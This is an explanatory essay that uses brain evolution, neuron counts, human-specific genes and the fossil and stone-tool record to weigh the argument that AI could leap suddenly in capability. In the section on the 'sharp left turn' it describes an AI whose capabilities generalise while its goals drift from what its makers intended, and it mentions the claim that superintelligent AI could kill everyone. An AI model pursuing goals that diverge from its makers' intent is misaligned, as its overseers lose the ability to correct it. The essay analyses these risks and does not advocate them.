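# Human evolution and cumulative culture as evidence for a sudden leap in AI capability

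## What is the argument from human evolution to a sudden leap in AI?

The argument from human evolution holds that artificial intelligence (AI) could leap in power after years of smooth progress, because a series of modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that dominates the planet. The argument mostly concerns "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is sudden, people will have little time to notice and fix mistakes.

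Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, give a short version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains contain the same parts, such as a visual cortex, an amygdala, and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no special "engineering" module that would explain the moon landings. The main visible difference is size, since the human brain is three or four times larger, and it grew to that size in small steps. Yet humans can do enormously more than chimpanzees, and that gap opened quickly by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AIs.

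Yudkowsky and Soares argue that smooth growth in one quantity can still have dramatic consequences. They are responding to people who find current AI trends reassuring. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that this length has grown roughly exponentially over several years. Such growth is fast but steady, so it seems likely to give some warning.

### The human lineage in outline

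The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly 6 million years ago from an ancestor that, as Woods and Hare note in *Out of Our Minds*, we share with both chimpanzees and bonobos. Chimpanzees have been evolving since then for as long as we have. Writers on AI often speak of the step "from chimps to humans", which wrongly suggests that humans evolved from chimpanzees. A hominin is any member of the human side of the split, living or extinct (much of the AI debate uses the older word "hominid").

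| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 million years ago | Human and chimpanzee lineages split |
| 3.3 or 2.6 million years ago | First stone tools (the older date is disputed) |
| 1.8 million years ago | *Homo erectus*, a larger-brained hominin that spread beyond Africa |
| 400,000–40,000 years ago | Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia |
| 300,000 years ago | Earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* |
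| 10,000 years ago | Farming |
| 200 years ago | Industry |

If 6 million years were compressed into one day, *Homo sapiens* would appear at about 10:48 p.m., farming would start less than three minutes before midnight, and industry would take up the last three seconds.

The argument uses the chimpanzee as a substitute for an ancestor whose brain nobody can examine. This is reasonable, but every hominin except *Homo sapiens* has died out, so comparing two living species leaves out all the intermediate ones and makes the gap look emptier than it was.

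### The chain-reaction comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to explain how a small cause can have such a large effect. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with *N* fissions, the number *g* generations later is *N* × *k*^*g*. The reaction dies away if *k* is slightly below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is slightly above 1. Adding a little more of the same material can move *k* past 1, even though the uranium and the neutrons behave as before. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an input near a critical value causes a large change in the outcome.

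Yudkowsky had used the comparison before, in his 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where his example was the first artificial chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in a squash court under a Chicago stadium. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. After adding layer 57, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each pull until the last, of twelve inches, when it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. *k* had reached 1.0006. At that value the reaction grows about four hundredfold over ten thousand generations, whereas at 0.9994 it would have shrunk by about the same factor.

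The fission example does not prove much about minds on its own. Fermi knew where the threshold lay because he had a theory of neutrons, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a MIRI report, and says in a footnote to the same uranium example that he does not intend an argument by analogy. Fission shows that a smooth change in input can produce an abrupt change in outcome. Proponents turn to human evolution for evidence that intelligence has a critical point of its own.

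### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share nearly all their structures and differ mainly in size.
2. The differences built up gradually, through ordinary natural selection.
3. Humans nonetheless gained vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees have, in a short time by evolutionary standards.
4. So there is at least one threshold effect somewhere between ape minds and human minds.
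5. AI systems face similar thresholds and have not yet passed all of them.
6. So a period of smooth AI progress could end in a sudden leap.

The inference from apes to machines depends entirely on the claim that AI faces similar thresholds, which is the claim the supplement supports least. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, denies that evolution resembles AI training closely enough for this inference to hold. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead disputes the inference to a threshold, arguing that natural selection was not favouring technology or science.

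The conclusion is also more modest than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares answer their title question with "Probably", and they say that their larger claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a fast takeoff. Thresholds matter to them because they affect how much warning people would get. They write that hominids needed millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the trip.

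### Three accounts of what changed

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what took our ancestors past the threshold. They mention communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of factors, and something nobody has thought of yet as possibilities. Most of the proposed causes in the wider debate belong to one of three accounts, and which account is true matters a good deal for AI.

On the scale account, a larger brain of the same kind was enough to produce the human leap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the case with neuron counts: the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second led to spaceships. If AI works this way, developers could keep enlarging a familiar design, get ordinary improvements nearly every time, and then get a leap from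 an enlargement that looked like all the others. The supplement puts GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, four years later. That growth makes a three- or fourfold enlargement seem easy, but it also means that AI went through about five enlargements of that size in four years without a takeoff.

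Yudkowsky himself doubts that larger brains alone explain human intelligence. He argued in 2013 that organs change size easily under selection, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* (an early hominin with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's) had been enough to make a human, evolution would have got there much sooner. He attributed most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information. AI Impacts raises an economic objection in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person). It argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, so a sudden leap would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly.

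The missing-ingredient account says that human ancestors acquired one new thing, or the last of several things that only work together. In *Surprised by Brains*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, a character called Believer suggests that "a single missing gear" might make the difference between walking and flying. For AI, this account predicts that systems without the ingredient will improve only within limits, however large they grow, and that whoever finds it will get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces. A related idea is a generality threshold, a level of ability beyond which a mind can master almost any domain. AI Impacts is unpersuaded. It notes that people have invented many simple and valuable things, and that these rarely caused large jumps, so to cause one, intelligence would have to be unusually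 simple even compared with those inventions.

The culture account attributes the human leap to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people improve over generations until no one person could have invented them alone. *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), a review in the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*, credits human brilliance to the sharing of information across communities and generations, not to "innate brainpower". On this view, the change in the brain may have been small, because it only had to be enough to start the accumulation. The philosopher Magnus Vinding applies this to AI in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), writing that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans is in an important sense "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". An AI that learns from human writing already starts with accumulated human knowledge.

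The culture account can still support a future leap in AI. Yudkowsky argued both sides of the point in 2013. He suggested that communication may have been a one-time threshold, but that humans may be only just over it. People pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another, and might copy themselves by the thousand. He also considered that going from no cultural accumulation to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot, but asked why, in that case, the printing press mattered so much when people could already speak and write. He was willing to believe that hominins had crossed real thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones lie in the past. The culture account could therefore support either the forecast that AI has already had its leap or the forecast that the leap will come once AIs start building on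 one another's discoveries.

### What exactly jumped?

A "leap" can be in inputs, ability or power. Inputs are what goes into a mind, such as brain tissue or computing hardware. Ability is what one mind can do when tested, as when a chimpanzee solves a puzzle. Power is what a species or a system gets done in the world. Putting a person on the moon takes power, most of which comes from many other people, including earlier generations.

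The evolutionary argument compares a gradual change in inputs with a huge change in power. Inputs affect power through ability, and nobody observed how ability changed. AI Impacts says the human case suggests, at most, a jump in the returns to intelligence, "if not in intelligence itself", and that those returns may come more from groups than from individuals. Soares has written that humans "sharply kinked" the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. These are all measures of power, and almost all the machines responsible were built in the last two centuries or so, hundreds of thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. The curves are therefore very little evidence of how suddenly human minds improved.

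An AI's power can also jump while its ability grows at a steady rate. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society becomes unrecognisable in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Change can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump well above what anyone would have predicted by extrapolating past progress on some measure. AI Impacts measures the size of these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, the best chess programs made a little over five years' worth of progress at once. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology; the group had verified around five such jumps. It excludes measures that start from zero, because the first of anything, such as a scooter, would count as an infinite improvement. If Vinding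 is right about culture, the human leap may also have started from zero, in which case this method would exclude it.

A process can be extremely fast without any discontinuity. The reaction rate in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, emerges late. Yudkowsky notes that if *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is smooth in both cases, but operators have time to put the control rod back only in the slower one.

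Arguments about takeoff suffer from the same confusion. Christiano, who usually argues for gradual takeoff, expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from February 2020, makes the related point that Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments can equally support a fast but continuous takeoff. Human evolution is ambiguous in the same way. A few million years is a short time in the history of life, but it spanned a few hundred thousand generations of hominins, and quite possibly none of them lived through anything that felt like a jump.

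### From the 2008 debate to the "sharp left turn"

Yudkowsky worked out most of this in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very rapidly. *Surprised by Brains*, one of the posts, is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence before. Skeptic reasons that because chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with the hominids, they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Believer thinks there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity" but, when pressed for a reason, offers only guesses. Yudkowsky meant the dialogue to discourage readers from dismissing strange outcomes out of hand, and he said in the comments that it wasn't supposed to settle anything.

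*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, published the next day, gives his own guess. Better modelling of other minds led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics. Selection did not speed up, but our ancestors "fell up the stairs" because each step raised the rewards for the next. He acknowledged that this was a story about a single case, and that the fossils hardly show what happened in what order.

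Hanson treated the arrival of humans as a drastic event, one of a few transitions to faster growth along with animal brains, farming and industry. But he doubted that a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. In a reply under *Surprised by Brains*, he argued that humans displaced their rivals so completely because a useful change in a hominid brain could not spread to chimpanzees. Farming and industry were less one-sided because people could copy them. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could copy an AI's improvements into a human head either. His answer leaves open whether other AIs could copy them, which was Hanson's main question.

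*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* used human evolution somewhat differently. In it, Yudkowsky focused less on a threshold than on whether improving a mind gets harder and harder. He saw no sign in the hominin record that each improvement took evolution much longer than the one before. He reasoned that if blind selection kept producing good returns, an AI that could use its own intelligence to become more intelligent should do far better. This argument is about the rate of improvement, and it could hold even if that rate never rises abruptly.

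Soares revived the argument in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment, meaning its fidelity to the goals its makers intended, does not. The model was again human evolution. Selection for having descendants gave apes hunger and a liking for sex, but when their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Soares also argued that the leap might not require self-improvement, because humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

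He knew the standard replies, including that the source of human power was "simply the invention of culture" and that nothing inside an existing culture could produce a similar leap, but he chose not to argue the matter in that post. In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede the point, saying that language and science may have been thresholds for our ancestors but need not be for AIs, which had some of both from the start.

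## How different is the human brain from a chimpanzee's, and how gradually did it grow?

For the argument from evolution to work, the human brain must differ only modestly from a chimpanzee's, and the difference must have built up gradually. Anatomists can measure the difference by weighing brains and counting their cells. How the difference developed is harder to establish, because brains do not fossilise. Researchers instead measure endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase, by casting or scanning the inside of a skull. Most fossil skulls need some reconstruction first, so the measurements are less exact than they look. Two methods gave 870 and 959 millilitres (ml) for the same skull from Ngawi in Java.

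### About three times the size

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average braincase volume of 405 ml for chimpanzees and about 1,330 ml for living humans. The human average is about 3.3 times the chimpanzee average, towards the low end of the "three or four times" that Yudkowsky and Soares give.

Whether this difference is modest depends partly on body size, since bigger primates tend to have bigger brains. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) estimated how brain size varies with body mass across more than 200 primate species, allowing for similarities due to shared ancestry. They excluded all hominins from the data and predicted that a primate with our body mass and place in the family tree would have a brain of 438 ml. Their figure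 for *Homo sapiens* was 1,478 ml, which is 238 per cent larger. The 1,478 ml figure comes from fossil skulls, which were roomier than ours. With today's average of 1,330 ml, the excess would still be huge, at around 200 per cent.

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports that the human brain is only 10 per cent larger than expected for a primate of our size, which looks incompatible with the figure of 238 per cent. Her comparison left out the great apes, and she suspects that the apes are the exception, with bodies too big for their brains. Miller and colleagues object that her calculation ignored shared ancestry and included humans in the trend line used to test them, which pulls the line towards them. They seem to be right, and 238 per cent is the better answer to the question they asked.

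Brain size relative to body size may be the wrong measure. Capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts performance better than any measure that corrects for body size. When Miller and colleagues dropped the correction, humans were no longer an outlier, because primate brains vary almost a thousandfold in size, from the mouse lemur's 1.6 ml upwards.

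### Counting neurons

Adult men have about 86 billion neurons, according to counts by Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, which turns brain tissue into a soup of loose cell nuclei and counts the neurons in samples of it. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Textbooks had for decades put the total at 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where that number came from, none could cite a source.

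Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. When one rodent species has ten times as many neurons as another, its brain is about 35 times larger, because the neurons also get bigger. For primates, the same increase in neurons makes the brain only about 11 times larger. A capuchin monkey therefore has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a 75-gram one. A 1.5-kilogram brain should contain 93 billion neurons by the primate rule, close to the 86 billion that humans have. Herculano-Houzel concludes that ours is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". The fit is looser for the cortex, where the rule predicts 25 billion neurons.

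Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) predicts from the primate rule that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Because this is a prediction and not a count, it largely restates the difference in brain size. Researchers counted 3.7 billion neurons in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. That implies roughly 7.4 billion for both hemispheres, so the gap would be smaller in the cortex, where humans would have a little over twice as many neurons as chimpanzees. The Astral Codex Ten essay assumed that humans have four times as many neurons overall.

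That essay's point about equal steps with unequal results doesn't depend on the exact multiple. Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts neurons, points out that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and that gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. She suggests that neurons gain from being combined, so ability might rise exponentially with their number and "might even be subject to a thresholding effect" at some critical point. This is close to the claim Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish, but it is a conjecture. She measured the number of neurons rather than the abilities they produce, and no one has found the critical point.

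An elephant's brain has about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as ours, according to the review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Almost all of them are in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. So if the number of neurons matters, their location must matter too.

Neurons also use a lot of energy. Each billion burns about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses about 516, roughly a quarter of what the body needs. The *In the Light of Evolution* chapter estimates from skull volumes that *Australopithecus* and its relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* 62 billion, and Neanderthals and their likely ancestors 76 to 90 billion. Herculano-Houzel doubts that an ape's raw diet could have fed such brains, and thinks that cooking made the later growth possible. If so, the brain may have stayed small for so long because hominins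 could not get enough calories to support a larger one, even if it would have been useful.

### Wiring, development and genes

The human brain could have the cell counts of a scaled-up ape brain and still be wired differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning, is more developed in humans. The evidence for this is mixed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The first comparison is of tissue and the second is of neurons, so they can both be true. Miller and colleagues likewise found that the human neocortex is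 about as large as one would expect from the rest of the human brain.

The two brains do differ at a finer scale. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports that dendrites, the branching fibres through which neurons receive signals, are longer and more branched in humans than in chimpanzees in all four cortical areas it examines. Semendeferi et al. (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, found that neurons at the very front of the human brain are spaced differently from those of apes, which may leave more room for connections. Neither result shows what these anatomical differences let a person do.

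Genetic differences are easier to connect to their effects, because researchers can add a gene to an animal or remove it from growing tissue. Much of this work concerns genes that were accidentally duplicated in the human lineage, which left the original in place and the copy free to change. The two best-studied cases are NOTCH2NL, which affects how many neurons the brain makes, and SRGAP2C, which affects how they connect.

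NOTCH2NL began as a partial copy of an older gene, NOTCH2. Early in development, stem cells in the brain can either divide to make more stem cells or turn into neurons. NOTCH2NL delays the change into neurons, so the stem cells multiply and eventually produce more neurons. According to *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development*, extra NOTCH2NL had this effect in mouse embryos and in organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. Removing the gene made the cells turn into neurons too early. People who lack the stretch of DNA containing NOTCH2NL often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones, but the stretch also contains other genes.

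*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 human versions of the region containing this gene with 12 from other apes. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all carry NOTCH2NL-like copies, some of which arose independently. None of these copies seems to produce a stable protein, probably because they lack a deletion of four DNA letters that the human copies have. Working human copies appeared between 3.7 and 2.2 million years ago.

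The importance of those four letters is easy to overstate. People today differ in which copies they carry, and a third of the human versions that Real and colleagues sequenced had lost one copy, NOTCH2NLB, because a near-identical neighbour had overwritten it. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* reports that later changes reduced production of the protein, so evolution apparently did not favour making as much of it as possible.

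The gene SRGAP2C arose about 2.4 million years ago as a copy of SRGAP2A. Its protein binds to the SRGAP2A protein and disables it. SRGAP2A normally limits the number of synapses, the contacts between neurons, and speeds up their maturation. When it is disabled, neurons form more synapses, which mature more slowly, as Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues (2019) describe in *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*. Human cortical neurons have both traits.

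Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, put the human gene into macaques and scanned four of them, along with four ordinary macaques, from the age of three months to three years. At three months the altered monkeys had smaller brains, but their brains were still growing at three years, after those of the ordinary monkeys had peaked. The altered monkeys also did better on tests of planning and carrying out movements. This evidence is about as direct as any on a human-specific gene, and it suggests that the gene slows brain development rather than increasing brain size. However, the study used very few animals, and each had several copies of the gene inserted at random places in its genome.

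These two genes are exceptions because their function is known. The review *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* lists six other genes involved in building synapses whose human-specific versions have no known effect. Nobody yet knows how many genetic changes it took to make a human brain, or which mattered most.

### Did it grow gradually?

Over the whole fossil record, the hominin brain grew gradually. The earliest likely hominins, 4 to 7 million years ago, had brains of around 350 ml, a little smaller than a chimpanzee's today. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines data from 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls covering the last 3.2 million years. A straight line fitted to the series gives growth of about 0.4 per cent per ten thousand years, which doubles brain volume about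 every 1.7 million years. For a hominin with a 1,000 ml brain, that is about 0.01 ml per generation, less than a drop of water.

However, a single trend line across 3 million years can hide changes in pace. When Gingerich sorted the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, he found four phases. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago. It grew until 1.5 million years ago, stalled until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until near the end of the last ice age. The boundaries between phases are imprecise. Some periods classed as growth begin 1.1 million years ago, and some classed as standstill last until 400,000 years ago.

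The width of the bins affects the result. With 50,000-year bins, the two phases of growth can no longer be distinguished from random drift. With 200,000-year bins, the growth remains but the standstills look like drift. This is because short intervals pick up brief fluctuations, including errors in dating and measurement, while long ones average them out and leave only the net change. Gingerich prefers 100,000 years because fossils from the middle of the series can be dated only to about that precision. This is a sensible choice, but it means the data can't show whether a spurt of growth took 100,000 years or 5,000.

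Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew within each species over time or whether each new species started with a bigger brain and then changed little. They split the age of each skull into two parts, the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average, and tested which part predicted brain size after accounting for body mass.

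The researchers had 285 skulls, many with uncertain dates, disputed species or no known body mass, so they built 1,000 versions of the dataset. In each, they drew every skull's age at random from its possible range and assigned each disputed skull at random to one of the species experts had proposed for it. They paired the datasets with 1,000 possible family trees and accepted a result only if it held in 95 per cent of the runs.

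Within each species, later skulls had larger brains than earlier ones. After accounting for this trend, neither differences in age between species nor the number of times a lineage had split helped predict brain size. The trend was also steeper in later species. It was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *Homo heidelbergensis* (a large-brained species that may be ancestral to both Neanderthals and modern humans) and steepest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues describe this as gradual but accelerating growth, and think it rules out the older view that brain size grew in brief jumps separated by long periods without change.

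Body mass is the weakest part of the study's data. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no individual estimate, so the study used a random value from the range for each skull's species. Random values would hide any link between brain and body size within a species, so the failure to find one is less informative than it looks. Still, such links are weak in living primates too, and filling the gaps by another method gave the same results.

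Tattersall and colleagues examine much the same skulls but argue that growth was far less orderly, with brain size rising mostly when new species appeared. African skulls from 2 million to 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth. *H. heidelbergensis* appears about 600,000 years ago with an average brain size of 1,227 ml. They also think that brains grew independently in at least three lineages: *H. erectus* in eastern Asia, the Neanderthals in Europe, and our own ancestors in Africa.

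These jumps are calculated from very few skulls. The average for *H. heidelbergensis* comes from six, and the average of 825 ml for *Homo ergaster*, an earlier African species, comes from four. Two African skulls from about a million years ago measure 995 ml, and another that is somewhat older measures 1,067 ml, so there were brain sizes between those of the two species. With so few skulls spread over a million years, gradual growth could look like a series of sudden jumps.

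| Study | Fossils | What it measures | How it groups them | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Püschel and colleagues | 285 skulls | Volume, allowing for body mass | Within and between species | Growth within species, faster in later ones |
| Gingerich | 233 skulls | Volume alone | One broad lineage, in bins of 100,000 years | Two phases of growth, two of standstill |
| Miller and colleagues | Averages for nine hominin species | Volume beyond what body mass predicts | One average per species | Accelerating growth |
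| Tattersall and colleagues | Averages for about 20 species, plus single skulls | Volume alone | Many separate species | Irregular growth, mostly with new species |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study sorts the skulls into species. In Java, for example, the brain of *H. erectus* averaged 917 ml at the oldest of three sites, 986 ml at a later one and 1,148 ml at the youngest, Ngandong. If all these skulls belong to one species, the brain grew within a species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, most of that growth becomes a jump between species. Püschel and colleagues reran their analysis with other classifications, but most of the changes they list merge species, whereas Tattersall argues that researchers recognise too few.

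Body size is another source of disagreement. As a species' body grows, its brain can grow too without becoming larger relative to its body, so a jump in absolute brain size may disappear after correcting for body size. Püschel and colleagues found that larger-bodied species did have larger brains, and in their model this is how later species kept the gains of earlier ones.

The dispute about species matters little for the argument about AI, because on every account the brain grew over millions of years and no single increase was nearly as large as the whole difference between apes and humans. Even if we take the averages of Tattersall and colleagues at face value, the largest increases between successive African species are about 35 per cent, from *Homo habilis* to *H. ergaster*, and about 50 per cent, from *H. ergaster* to *H. heidelbergensis*.

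The disagreement matters more for explaining why the brain grew. If each improvement raised the rewards for the next, as Yudkowsky guessed in 2008, growth should have accelerated. Püschel and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both say their results fit a feedback loop between brains and something like culture or language. Miller and colleagues' evidence is thin, because it rests on nine species averages and a narrow margin between the two best models. A standstill of 800,000 years is also hard to reconcile with a runaway process, unless something such as food limited growth. Tattersall and colleagues take the irregularity as evidence against social feedback and look for a cause that acted on several lineages at once, though they admit nobody knows what it was.

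The dates of the genetic changes don't closely match the growth in brain size either. Working copies of NOTCH2NL appeared between 3.7 and 2.2 million years ago and SRGAP2C about 2.4 million years ago, when, by Gingerich's reckoning, brain size was constant or had yet to start increasing. These genes may have helped make later growth possible, but they did not trigger it immediately.

### Small brains that lasted

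Two species with small brains lived at the same time as hominins with much larger ones. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of about 512 ml, based on two skulls. It lived some 300,000 years ago, when people at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had brains of 1,375 and 1,467 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, lived around 100,000 years ago and, based on one skull, had a brain of 426 ml, barely larger than a chimpanzee's.

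Researchers disagree about how to treat the two species. Gingerich plots them but leaves them out of his calculations because he is tracing the lineage that led to us. Tattersall and colleagues don't think the two species belong in the genus *Homo*, and suspect that their ancestors never had large brains. Püschel and colleagues include them, and found that treating them separately changed little. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is how our own ancestors changed. But it makes growth look more inevitable than it was, because a study that follows only the lineage leading to the largest brain is bound to find growth.

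The abilities of these small-brained hominins are much harder to establish. Excavators found stone tools in the same cave deposits as *H. floresiensis*. Lee Berger and colleagues, who had recovered the bones of *H. naledi* from the Rising Star cave system, made stronger claims about that species in 2023, arguing that it buried its dead there and engraved the walls. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied in the *Journal of Human Evolution* that the evidence showed neither. They argued that the team had not ruled out natural explanations for the bodies' location, and that nobody had dated the engravings or shown who made them.

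If Berger is right, a hominin with little more than a third of our brain volume did things that most archaeologists associate with *H. sapiens* and Neanderthals, so brain size alone cannot have been the threshold. In 2018 Ralph Holloway and colleagues had already reported that casts of its braincase show a humanlike pattern of folds at the front, so perhaps its brain was small but organised like ours. But inferring folds from the inside of a skull is contentious, and the case for burial has not convinced most of its critics. For now, *H. naledi* shows that a hominin could survive with a small brain, but provides little evidence of what else such a brain could do.

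### Shape changed after size

Our own species had roughly its present brain size from the start. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared scans of the braincases of 20 *H. sapiens* fossils of different ages with those of living people. By 300,000 years ago, brain volume was already within today's range, but the braincase was long and low, more like a Neanderthal's. It gradually became rounder, and reached the modern range of shapes only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

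This could mean that the brain kept reorganising long after it had stopped growing, a late change that measurements of size would miss. In living children, the rounding happens around birth and in the first months of life, when much of the brain's wiring forms. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2022. They found that early *H. sapiens* children from Ethiopia and Israel had braincases shaped like those of children today, and that the differences appeared only later in childhood, as the face and the base of the skull kept growing. They attributed the rounding to changes in the face rather than the brain, but under either explanation it was also gradual.

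Human brains have shrunk since late in the last ice age. *H. sapiens* skulls from that time have an average brain volume of 1,499 ml, about 170 ml more than those of living people. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that language made thinking more efficient, so people needed less brain tissue. That explanation is speculative, but the shrinkage itself counts against equating brain size with power, since it overlaps with the period in which humans took over the planet.

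### What "a small change" can mean

In one sense the change was small, because a few genes may account for much of it. Four missing letters of DNA seem to separate a working NOTCH2NL gene from a useless one. But a gene that keeps stem cells dividing for longer can affect billions of neurons, so a few mutations need not mean a small change in the brain. Skeptic, in Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue, makes this mistake when he infers similar abilities from similar genomes.

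The change was also small in each generation, but this is true of almost everything that evolves. Whales descend from dog-sized land animals through steps too small to notice. Such small steps show that the change came about by ordinary evolution, but they give no reason to expect a threshold.

The threshold argument depends on a different comparison, between the size of the last step and that of earlier steps that had less effect. Neuron counts support it, since the threefold increase from gorilla to human was no larger than the increase from baboon to gorilla. But humans also have longer dendrites than chimpanzees and synapses that mature more slowly, and any such difference might have mattered more than the number of neurons. Separating these effects would require a primate with a human-sized brain and ape wiring, or the reverse. *H. naledi* may come closest to having an ape-sized brain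 with human wiring, so it matters whether it really buried its dead.

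## Does the archaeological record show a sudden advance in technology?

Skulls are weak evidence of what hominins could do, and artifacts are better evidence. If human ancestors crossed a threshold, their technology should have begun to improve faster at some point. It clearly did eventually, but archaeologists have proposed dates for the decisive change ranging from about 2 million to 50,000 years ago.

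### Counting techniques

Stone tools are the only record of technology spanning the last 3.3 million years, because wood and fibre usually rot. A toolmaker, or knapper, strikes sharp flakes off a lump of stone called a core, and may use the flakes, the core or both.

The archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compare stone tools by counting "procedural units", distinct techniques that leave recognisable traces. Their 2023 paper, *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, lists 33 of them, such as hitting the core with a hard hammer, turning it between blows, resting it on an anvil, grinding it, and heating the stone so that it flakes more easily. They used published descriptions and drawings to mark each technique as present or absent, following a written codebook.

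News reports usually call these units "steps", which is slightly misleading. Striking 200 flakes with a hammerstone counts as one unit, the same as striking one flake. The count reflects how many different things a toolmaker had to know, and is a poor measure of how long the work took.

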